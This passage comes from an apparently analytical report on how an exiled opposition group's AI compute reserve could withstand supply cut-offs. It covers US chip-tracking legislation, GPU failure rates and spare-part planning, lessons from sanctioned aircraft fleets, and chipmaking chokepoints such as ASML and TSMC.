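The audit option would suit a disconnected reserve because its chips could be checked without a network connection. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that supports the bill, emphasizes this flexibility, but the Secretary would choose the method. Under the June text, requirements could also "vary by geographical region and by party," so a hostile Secretary could allow audits for banks but require signal-delay checks for one political organization.

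The June text still says that nothing in the measure may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. (Geofencing restricts a device to certain places.) This clause keeps the measure from ordering a kill switch but does not prohibit one, so CAIS Action Fund overstates the protection when it describes the bill as explicitly forbidding kill switches. A companion clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers, and a Secretary who wanted a kill switch might try to impose it as a condition of an export license.

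Supporters also emphasize that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. But the June text would let the Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. This record could be the most dangerous part of the measure for an opposition group. The power to verify locations also covers chips that companies have already exported, so it could plausibly extend to the H100s in an existing reserve, even though the requirement for a security mechanism would mainly affect new deliveries and transfers.

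The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, Senator Banks's office reported that the Senate's defense bill would include it along with two other measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and expects the final package within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators could still change the wording, including the clause on kill switches.

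### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures, although they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives Foster's account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this."

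Nvidia's decision of November 30 largely settles whether basic tracking can work, because a company is unlikely to impose an infeasible system on its own customers. Whether tracking can catch smugglers is still uncertain, because customers who install Fleet Intelligence have agreed to report, and smugglers have a strong reason not to. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who wants the bill to be stricter, objects that it requires only "periodic" audits and thinks inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites.

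The other objections are about security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers new ways into the systems that chips run. The risk depends on the design, because an audit adds no software, while an agent that constantly reports to an outside service is another program that could have flaws. Nvidia has published the code for its agent, so customers can at least inspect what it sends.

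A less revealing system might also be possible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a proposal in which machines regularly confirm that they are still near one another. An outsider would learn that the machines were still together, but not exactly where they were. A reserve might accept this more readily than a central map of its chips.

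### What an entrencher could do with the data

The location of a publicly declared reserve is already known. A data center that draws 14 megawatts needs a large electricity connection and visible cooling equipment, and journalists may have photographed it. A signal showing that its chips are within 800 km of Oslo would add nothing. Location data would be more useful to an entrencher looking for chips that their owners had hidden.

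Signal delay alone would be a poor way to find chips. It only narrows a chip's location to a circle, which covers about 2 million square kilometers if the radius is 800 km. At 10 km, the best precision in IAPS's range, the circle covers about 314 square kilometers, and an investigator could probably identify a 14-megawatt data center in an area that size. The analysts' five servers would be much harder to find, since they could be in the back of a warehouse and would not respond to a signal if they were offline.

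An entrencher with a complete record of sales could still learn something from the chips that didn't respond. If the record listed 10,000 GPUs and only 9,960 responded, 40 would be unaccounted for, the same number as in the analysts' five servers. Those 40 might be in use elsewhere, but they might also have failed or be in storage as spares. The entrencher would then want to know who had bought, moved and worked with them.

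The names in such a record could therefore be more useful than the locations. If a Norwegian data center leased a bank's old GPUs to an exiled party, a signal would show only that the chips were still in Norway, but the record of current users would reveal the party. A central record would also combine the customer files that data centers already compile because of the November 2026 rule. CSET's independent operator would protect the record only if the entrencher could not force the operator to hand it over. An operator in Switzerland might refuse an order from Washington, which would be much harder for one in Virginia.

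Location checks would also give an entrencher something to demand in exchange for supplies. Nvidia could refuse to provide signed firmware or a replacement GPU until the owner's other chips had answered a challenge. A commercial version of this arrangement already exists. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A reseller in the region told Martin that it would gladly install the software if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

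A reserve would face the hardest choice before a cut-off, while it was still buying. To get its 500 spare GPUs, it might have to let Nvidia record where all the others were. Once deliveries had stopped for good, the owners would gain nothing by answering further demands and could ignore them. They would lose little by disclosing a site that was already public, but would have good reason to resist running a monitoring agent there. Activity data might show when a training run began, and a hacker could use a list of software versions to work out which security fixes the servers lacked.

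Knowing the exact building would also help an entrencher pressure the people it depends on. Officials could threaten the landlord or the electricity supplier with sanctions, or ask the host government to close the site. Spies could approach the staff. This may be the most serious danger for a small hidden reserve, because its operators have no guards and rely on its location staying secret.

### Why finding a chip does not stop it

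If all 10,000 GPUs in the example reserve answered a challenge and officials in Washington learned that they were in Norway, the GPUs would keep working. A challenge has a chip sign a number and includes no command to stop. Fleet Intelligence also only collects data. To shut the GPUs down, an entrencher would still have to persuade the host state, hack the servers or send someone to the building.

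Restricting a chip based on its location would require a separate feature, which IAPS calls region locking and compares to printers that reject ink cartridges sold for another part of the world. A region-locked chip could shut down if nobody could verify its location, or it could slow its connections to other chips until the owner gave an explanation. Designers could also combine location checks with chips that need a license to keep running, so that a chip received a new license only after a check confirmed it was in an approved place.

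Combining location checks with licences that chips need to keep running would be especially dangerous for a reserve that kept its chips offline for safety. The licensing authority could treat chips that didn't respond to a check like chips that responded from a forbidden country, and they would stop working even though nobody had moved them.

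## Running without spare parts

A GPU that can run without anyone's permission will keep working until it breaks. Owners normally return a broken GPU to the server's maker under warranty and receive a replacement. After a cut-off, the maker may refuse to replace it, and a cautious maker may refuse even while US guidance still allows servicing. The owners then have only the hardware on site, so they need to know how often GPUs fail permanently.

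### Errors, interruptions and permanent failures

Published failure rates for GPUs range from less than 1 percent a year to more than 20 percent, partly because they cover different events. An error is a fault that the machine records, such as a corrupted number in memory. An interruption is anything that stops a job. A permanent failure is one that no restart or repair can fix, and only these failures cause attrition.

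GPUs can have many critical errors but few permanent failures, as happened on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the logs of Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days, counting a burst of identical messages as one error. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821, but the operators replaced only four A100s and two H100s.

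Most errors did no lasting damage because GPUs can work around many faults. An H100 has spare rows of memory and can replace a bad row with a spare at the next reset. If that fails, the driver can stop the affected program and avoid the bad part of the memory. Together, these methods dealt with 92 percent of the H100s' uncorrectable memory errors. Other faults cleared when staff reset the GPU or restarted the server. One memory error put a server out of use for 19 hours, but on average Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99 percent of the time.

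The six replacements amount to annual rates of about 0.4 percent for the A100s and 0.8 percent for the H100s. Because only two H100s were replaced, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's GPUs also ran under easy conditions, with liquid cooling and average utilization of 41 to 51 percent. Its H100s are a version that Nvidia packages with its own CPU, so they may not fail at the same rate as those in ordinary eight-GPU servers.

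The operators had also removed many bad parts before Cui and colleagues started counting. Delta had a critical error about every nine minutes during early testing and every 84 minutes afterward. A reserve's owners could do the same by running new servers hard for a few months while they are under warranty.

Meta's records show what happens under much heavier use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on its Llama 3 models, lists the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory caused 72, for a total of 220. As an annual rate:

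(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent

Counting every other GPU fault on the list would raise this figure to 11 percent. Meta does not say how many of the GPUs it discarded, but many probably worked again after a reset. Nine percent is therefore a pessimistic estimate of permanent loss.

Meta has since improved on this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 30 percent of them, or about 3 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs if each server holds eight. Some other GPU faults are in a category shared with other devices, and including that whole category would raise the rate to 5. Counting interruptions can overstate the number of bad machines, since Meta's staff traced 37 interruptions from wrong calculations to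 seven servers.

*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes the closest match to an unsupported reserve, a much smaller system of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs that ran language models for a year without vendor support. A restart or reboot resolved 50 of the 58 incidents. The other eight needed new parts: five processors, two network cards and only one GPU.

| System | What the operators counted | Rate per GPU per year |
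|---|---|---|
| Delta, 448 A100s | Four replacements in 895 days | 0.4% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | Two replacements in 146 days | 0.8% |
| 128 second-hand V100s | One failed GPU in a year | 0.8% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | About 3% |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| Titan, 18,688 K20Xs | Nodes lost per day at the worst point | 23% |

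On this evidence, 2 percent a year is a sensible planning figure for permanent failures in a busy reserve. It is more than twice the replacement rate on Delta and below the interruption rates at Meta. But Titan's experience shows that the rate can exceed 9 percent.

### Titan's bad circuit boards

Titan was a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with one GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes. In its first two years, GPUs failed only about once a week. An owner extrapolating from that rate would have expected to lose about 0.3 percent of them a year.

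Failures on Titan began to climb in July 2015. At the peak, the machine was losing 12 nodes a day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Engineers eventually found that resistors on the circuit boards were corroding because of a manufacturing defect. The processor chips were sound, but staff could not easily repair the boards, and Nvidia no longer made that model. The laboratory got enough replacements, some perhaps newly manufactured, to swap 9,500 GPUs by July 2017.

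In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied 19,319 Titan GPUs from before 2016. They found that 4,220 (22 percent) had suffered one of the two kinds of failure associated with the bad resistors, many at around three and a half years of age. Delta's H100 data covered only 146 days, so they could not have revealed a defect that takes years to appear.

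An isolated reserve could not get thousands of replacement GPUs. If its GPUs failed at Titan's worst rate, the example reserve would lose about 2,100 in a year. Its owners could limit the risk by buying chips from several production batches or buying some from AMD, although a mixed fleet takes more work to run.

Running the GPUs cooler would also help. Titan's GPUs failed sooner near the top of a cabinet, where it was hotter, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also found lower survival there. Nvidia used each GPU's age, position and exposure to heat to predict which would fail, and at the peak its predictions were more than 90 percent accurate. The owners of a reserve could keep similar records and move their most valuable jobs off the GPUs at greatest risk.

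### How fast the example reserve would shrink

If GPUs fail at a constant annual rate *r* and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is:

S(t) = e^(−rt)

At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, the share of GPUs still working would be e^(−0.27), or 76 percent, after three years and e^(−0.45), or 64 percent, after five. The reserve would have about 7,630 working GPUs after three years and 6,380 after five.

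The number of complete servers falls much faster if staff don't move working GPUs between servers. An eight-GPU server is complete only if all eight GPUs have survived, which has a probability of S(t)^8, or e^(−8rt). At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, only 12 percent of servers would be complete after three years. If staff moved working GPUs from damaged servers to fill the gaps in others, 76 percent could be complete.

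| | 2% a year, after 3 years | 2% a year, after 5 years | 9% a year, after 3 years | 9% a year, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers complete if nobody moves GPUs | 62% | 45% | 12% | 3% |
| GPUs working, and servers complete with full reuse | 94% | 90% | 76% | 64% |
| Copies of Kimi K3 with full reuse (250 at the start) | 235 | 226 | 190 | 159 |
| Days for a training run of 10^26 operations (290 at the start) | 310 | 320 | 380 | 450 |

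Even in the worst column, the public service could still support about 318,000 of its original 500,000 users. The analysts have a very large margin because they need only 40 GPUs. With random failures at 9 percent a year, 10,000 GPUs would take about 60 years to fall to 40, though the hardware would wear out long before then.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant failure rate. Electronics often fail more when they are new and when they are wearing out than in between. Long forecasts are uncertain even for hard drives, which have much longer and better failure records than H100s. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) tests several models of aging against 13 years of data from Backblaze, a storage company. Models that match past failures about equally well can give very different forecasts. For one type of drive,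 long-range survival forecasts range from 52 to 79 percent, depending on what the modelers assume about failure rates across the whole fleet.

Five years is still a realistic working life for an AI chip. The common belief that AI chips wear out in two or three years usually confuses physical failure with loss of market value. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that companies overestimate the useful life of their chips because newer ones do far more work per dollar and per watt. That matters a great deal to a company that rents out GPUs, but much less to an owner who can't buy any others.

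Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its GPUs intensively for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). A reserve could also move its chips to lighter work as they age, from training to the public service and finally to the analysts.

### Moving GPUs between servers

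Full reuse takes skilled work. In an eight-GPU H100 server, each GPU is a module on a shared baseboard, which also carries the four switch chips that connect the GPUs. A technician must remove a large heat sink, transfer the module without damaging its connectors, replace the heat-conducting material, and test the result. At 9 percent a year, the example reserve would lose about 900 GPUs in its first year, or two or three a day. At 2 percent, it would lose about four a week, which a small team could handle.

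After three years at a 9 percent annual GPU failure rate, reusing every working GPU would leave 954 complete servers and 296 without GPUs. Those 296 would also supply processors, memory, fans, network cards and power supplies for the rest.

The owners could also keep using incomplete servers. A server with seven working H100s has 560 gigabytes of GPU memory, so six of them could hold Kimi K3, which normally takes five full servers. Programs usually divide a model among two, four or eight GPUs in a server, so the staff would have to adapt the software, and the model might run more slowly. Even so, a reserve that never moved any GPUs would lose much less than the 12 percent figure suggests.

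Some unreliable GPUs can keep doing useful work too. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. It recommends giving such machines short jobs that are easy to repeat, or lowering their clock speed if that makes failures less likely.

After replacing half of Titan's GPUs, Oak Ridge similarly steered large jobs toward the newer ones. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 old GPUs would fail about every 11 hours, compared with every 57 hours on new ones. A reserve could keep its most reliable GPUs for training and use the rest to answer users' questions, since a failure while answering questions affects only one copy of the model.

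### How many spares to buy

To keep all 10,000 GPUs running for five years, the owners would need about 4,500 spares if 9 percent failed each year (10,000 × 0.09 × 5) and about 1,000 if 2 percent did. The 500 spares mentioned earlier would last less than seven months at the higher rate and two and a half years at the lower one. After that, the number of working GPUs would start to fall.

Buying 4,500 spares would increase the number of GPUs by almost half, which few opposition groups could justify based on a pessimistic guess. Buying 1,000 would be easier to justify. The owners could also run the spares from the start and accept a gradual decline from a higher peak, but stored GPUs use no electricity and don't heat up. Spares may also get cheaper, because falling rents tend to lower second-hand prices. Princeton CITP reports that the hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8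 to about $2.10 in December 2025.

A small reserve needs proportionally more spares because its failure rate can stray further from the average. Suppose the analysts' five servers had no larger reserve to draw on. At a failure rate of 2 percent a year, they should expect four GPU failures in five years, and one extra server with eight GPUs would almost certainly be enough. At 9 percent they should expect 18, and buying eight servers instead of five would be an inexpensive way for a small group to get a 93 percent chance of keeping 40 GPUs running throughout.

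### The other parts that fail

GPUs are the hardest parts to replace, but other parts can stop a server too.

| Part | Evidence of failures | Main suppliers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU baseboard | Little published data | Nvidia | Only from another server of the same type |
| Network cards, switches and cables | 42 interruptions in Meta's 54-day run | Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Arista (US); Huawei (China) | Good for Ethernet, poor for Nvidia's InfiniBand |
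| Optical transceivers | Roughly 44 hard failures a year in the example reserve | Coherent, Lumentum (US); InnoLight, Eoptolink (China) | Good, though some switches reject unapproved brands |
| Processors and ordinary memory | Four interruptions in Meta's run | Intel, AMD, Micron (US); Samsung, SK hynix (South Korea) | Good, with a large second-hand market |
| Solid-state drives | Three interruptions in Meta's run | Samsung, SK hynix; Kioxia (Japan); Micron; YMTC (China) | Very good |
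| Power supplies | Three interruptions in Meta's run | Mostly Taiwanese companies | Fair, since many fit only certain servers |
| Fans and pumps | Little published data | Companies in many countries | Good, sometimes with adapters |

Meta's counts understate the failures of some parts. Servers usually have more power supplies and fans than they need, so one can fail without interrupting work. The owners should stock these parts based on how many they replace in their first year of operation.

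Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light for the cables between servers. Like GPUs, they have many temporary faults for each permanent one. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection of one permanent failure per 10 million hours of use and one brief loss of connection per 300,000 hours. At about five transceivers per GPU, the example reserve would have 50,000, of which 44 would fail permanently each year, and there would be four brief losses of connection a day. The projection comes from a presentation slide, not from measurements. The paper also cites a measured rate from Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month. With one such link per GPU, the reserve would have about 70 link failures a year. A few hundred spare transceivers would therefore probably last five years.

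Some failures need a software fix instead of a new part. In Meta's newer training job, a firmware bug prevented some solid-state drives from saving data. Normally the drive's maker would supply corrected firmware. A reserve that had lost its support contract might have to replace the drives with another brand, which is at least possible for storage.

### Doing without the maker's technicians

The maker's engineers have also seen the same fault at hundreds of other sites, and they have diagnostic programs and repair instructions that the company does not publish. *DumpsterCluster* warns that operators without vendor support must learn to diagnose and repair hardware themselves or replace more of it.

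Large training runs need this knowledge most. At the interruption rates of Meta's two jobs, a run on all 1,250 servers would stop three to five times a day. Meta's automated systems usually found the faulty server and restarted the job, and Salpekar and colleagues report that the 32,000-GPU job still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. But when a GPU produced wrong numbers without raising an error, finding it could take staff several days. A reserve would need to build and rehearse its own system before a cut-off, and train enough people that losing one or two would not cripple it.

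Independent workshops can do some repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia AI chips that US rules barred from China, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. They worked without Nvidia's help, often for a small fraction of the price of a new GPU. A good workshop can replace a fan or a failed power component, but it would struggle with the high-bandwidth memory, which sits inside the same sealed package as the processor. Both of the H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults, so a workshop might not have been able to repair either.

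### Russia's airliners and Iran's F-14s

Two fleets of aircraft have kept flying for years after their suppliers cut them off, and both lasted longer than many outsiders expected. No large AI data center has yet run for years after such a cutoff.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines had more than 600 Airbus and Boeing jets. Western governments banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia, and the manufacturers stopped providing technical support. In June the Russian government advised airlines to strip some planes for parts to keep others flying, and planned to have about two-thirds of the foreign fleet still in service at the end of 2025. By August 2022, according to Reuters, Aeroflot was taking parts from an almost new Airbus A350.

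Smuggling and indirect trade mattered at least as much as stripping aircraft for parts. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Tajikistan. In 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 to Iran for repairs. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, about 95 million in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024. The newest aircraft were the hardest to keep flying. By late 2024 about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were grounded, mainly because local workshops could not overhaul their engines.

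Iran's case covers a much longer period. By the 1979 revolution, the United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah's government. It then stopped supplying parts and missiles, and the American technicians went home. Iran still flew the planes throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Crews stripped some aircraft to repair others, agents bought parts on the black market, and Iranian workshops learned to make many of the simpler ones.

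Without spare parts, Iran could fly fewer of its F-14s, and those that flew were less capable. Estimates of how many could fly at any one time during the war range from about ten to several dozen. Iran also ran short of the plane's long-range missiles and tried to adapt a ground-launched one to replace them. The US Navy, the only other user, retired its F-14s in 2006, and Congress later banned the sale of surplus parts to keep them from reaching Iran. A few Iranian F-14s were still flying in the 2020s, more than 40 years after the cut-off.

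### Where GPUs differ from aircraft

A compute reserve would be easier to keep running than a fleet of aircraft. An aircraft missing one critical part can't take off, but a reserve of 10,000 GPUs can lose 1,000 and still use the rest. When a GPU fails, usually only some work is lost, while a failed engine part can kill everyone on board, so a reserve's owners can run doubtful hardware until it breaks. GPUs of the same type are also interchangeable, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase.

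The comparison with aircraft is too optimistic about manufacturing. An Iranian workshop could copy a bracket, a seal or a tire, and Russia has a large aircraft industry, but nobody in a typical host state could copy an H100 or its memory. Once the spares are gone, the owners can only move the surviving GPUs around or find more second-hand. An old aircraft also keeps its original speed and range, and passengers don't mind that newer planes burn less fuel, but a reserve that tries to train competitive models falls behind newer hardware even if every chip survives.

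Both fleets also had state support. Russia and Iran had customs services that ignored illicit imports, state banks to pay foreign traders, and thousands of trained mechanics. An exiled party would have none of these unless the host state helped. It might not be able to buy parts as successfully as Aeroflot did, so it has more reason than an airline to stockpile them early.

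## Stopping the supply of new chips and chipmaking machines

Spare GPUs slow a reserve's decline, but only new chips can reverse it. An entrencher can cut off new chips at several stages, from the software engineers use to design them to the delivery of finished servers.

### From design software to server

Nvidia designs its chips with electronic design software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and checks the layout for errors. The Taiwanese company TSMC then builds the chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For most layers, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch or add material along the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and coarser ones need deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Manufacturing takes about three months.

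A memory company stacks memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side in one package, and a server maker builds servers with eight packages each.

| Stage | Main suppliers and their share | Governments with power over them | How soon a complete cut-off would reduce deliveries of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, about three quarters | US; also Germany, where Siemens is based | A year or more, because chips already in production need no new design |
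| EUV lithography | ASML, 100 percent | Netherlands; US, through American parts | Years if ASML stops selling machines, but perhaps weeks if it stops servicing them |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, about 90 percent | Taiwan; US, through American tools | A few weeks to a few months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (the largest), Samsung and Micron, nearly all | South Korea, US | Weeks or months, depending on stocks |
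| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC; also ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (US) | Taiwan, US | Weeks |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, over 60 percent | US | At once |

The times in the last column are rough judgments. TSMC's share is for 2023 and comes from CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Nvidia's share is of the world's AI computing power and comes from *AI chip production*, a database by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. It is lower than the 85 percent that Fishman gives for Nvidia's share of the chip market, probably because Epoch's total also counts chips that Google and Amazon design largely for themselves. The lower share does not make a reserve much safer from a cutoff, because Google and Amazon are American companies and TSMC makes their chips too.

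Only a cut-off near the end of this chain can target a single customer. For example, an entrencher in Washington could forbid Nvidia to ship chips to the reserve. One in The Hague could stop ASML from serving TSMC, but that would also deprive Nvidia, Apple and the Dutch economy of new chips.

Threatening a cut-off would harm such a government less than carrying one out. South Korea, for example, could threaten to cut off Nvidia's memory supplies unless Nvidia stopped selling to the reserve. An order the size of the example reserve would be worth $300 million, less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue, so Nvidia would have little reason to resist.

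### Why lithography matters to a reserve that owns no lithography machines

Finished chips don't need lithography machines to keep working, but lithography determines who else could make replacements. If several friendly states paid for a chip factory independent of TSMC, it would need EUV machines, which only ASML makes, to produce processors as good as the H100 at a reasonable cost. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, estimates that one machine takes 18 months to build. ASML would need the Dutch government's permission to export the machines to some destinations, and the US government could also interfere because ASML makes their light source in San Diego.

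The factory could instead use DUV machines and expose the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, does this because it can't buy EUV machines. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so the factory produces fewer working chips at a higher cost. ASML dominates the market for the best DUV machines too, and its main competitor, Nikon, is in Japan, a close American ally.

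### ASML's reported remote shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Two sources said that US officials had privately expressed concern about what would happen after an attack. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

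According to these sources, ASML could force the shut-off through the regular servicing and updates that the machines need. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) notes that ASML says on its website that its software "steers and controls" its lithography systems, but adds that it is uncertain whether the company can force a shut-off. The report is plausible, though American, Dutch and Taiwanese officials had an interest in making Beijing believe it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate.

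The dispute over a switch may not matter much. Bloomberg's sources also said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so ASML could disable them by withholding those parts. TSMC's staff do some routine maintenance themselves, which might delay the effect, but they don't make the parts. A GPU is much easier to run without its maker's help, because it has no mirrors to clean or lasers to align.

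### Chip factories that lost foreign service

The United States has twice withdrawn engineers from Chinese chip factories, with very different results. In October 2018, it put Fujian Jinhua, a new maker of memory chips, on the Entity List. American engineers who were installing and adjusting the company's machines left within days, and its Taiwanese partner suspended their joint work. Fujian Jinhua had barely begun trial production and had reportedly stopped by the following spring.

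In October 2022 new US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. The equipment makers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of the memory maker YMTC, which later cut jobs and delayed its expansion. But YMTC already had a working factory and experienced engineers. It kept producing, bought more Chinese machines and later made denser memory.

SMIC also continued to make advanced chips. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than many American officials had expected SMIC to manage. Bloomberg found that SMIC had made the processor with older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers.

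These cases suggest that losing service can shut down a factory that is still starting up but only slows one that is already running well. ASML continued to service many DUV machines in China, though, so the cases don't show what complete isolation would do. The lesson of Fujian Jinhua for owners of a reserve is to finish installing and testing their servers before a cut-off is likely.

### What the MATCH Act would add

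The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would come much closer to completely isolating China's leading chipmakers. Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the bill in April with senators from both parties. It would direct the Commerce Department to deny licenses for selling or servicing important chipmaking machines in China and other "countries of concern". This countrywide ban would exempt chip factories already owned by companies from outside those countries. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) names five Chinese companies that would lose access to all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support: Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

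The bill's definition of servicing covers both on-site and remote help, so an ASML engineer who explained a fault by telephone would be servicing the machine. The definition includes repairs, training, troubleshooting, "updating software or firmware" and sharing good maintenance practices.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they didn't, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. It could claim authority over foreign machines that have any American content or contain chips presumably made with American technology, which would cover nearly all modern machines.

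The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) from IO+, a Dutch technology news site. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Supporters have tied the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego thinks the act is too broad and may have to wait until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister planned to lobby against the act in Washington on December 9 and 10.

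The bill covers chip factories, so it wouldn't restrict the servicing of a GPU in Norway. It could still hurt a reserve kept out of reach of an entrencher in Washington, because it would weaken the Chinese companies most likely to offer an alternative to Nvidia. It would help opponents of an entrencher in Beijing. The bill's definition of servicing is broad enough that a later Congress or president could copy it into a rule on AI servers.

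### Five weeks without design software

In 2025 the United States briefly cut off China's supply of chip design software, which is used at a much earlier stage of the chain. In late May the Commerce Department informed Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA by letter that they needed licenses to sell the software to China. Synopsys almost immediately told its employees there to stop sales and support, and it withdrew its financial forecast.

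On July 2 the department dropped the requirement as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earths. The cut-off had lasted about five weeks, too short a time to learn much about its effect on Chinese chips. Designing an advanced chip takes years, and customers could generally keep using installed software until their licenses ran out. If the cut-off had lasted longer, they would have lost bug fixes and the data files that adapt the software to new factory processes.

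The episode is better evidence of how quickly companies obey than of how much damage they can do. It also shows the value of having something to trade. China could offer access to rare earths, but an exiled party has no comparable supply to withhold and would need its host state to bargain on its behalf.

### Nexperia and retaliation

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government cited fears that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. China retaliated four days later by banning exports from Nexperia's plants in China.

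The Netherlands had authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but a chip packaging and testing plant in Dongguan handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding something the other needed.

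China soon allowed some exports again, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. The company remained split. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In an interview, Nexperia's interim chief executive said the two halves could still reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). But a few days later, a Dutch court placed new restrictions on Wingtech (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

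Nexperia's Chinese half found other wafers surprisingly fast. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes its top executive as saying it went from the cut-off to mass production on large wafers in less than 11 months. This is the company's own claim, reported in Chinese state media. Nexperia mostly makes basic components, such as transistors and diodes, that many other factories can also make, but nobody could replace an H100 that way.

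The main warning for a host state is that supplies could be cut off quickly. If Norway took over the Norwegian branch of a server maker, the factories abroad could stop shipping the same week.

### China as another source of AI chips

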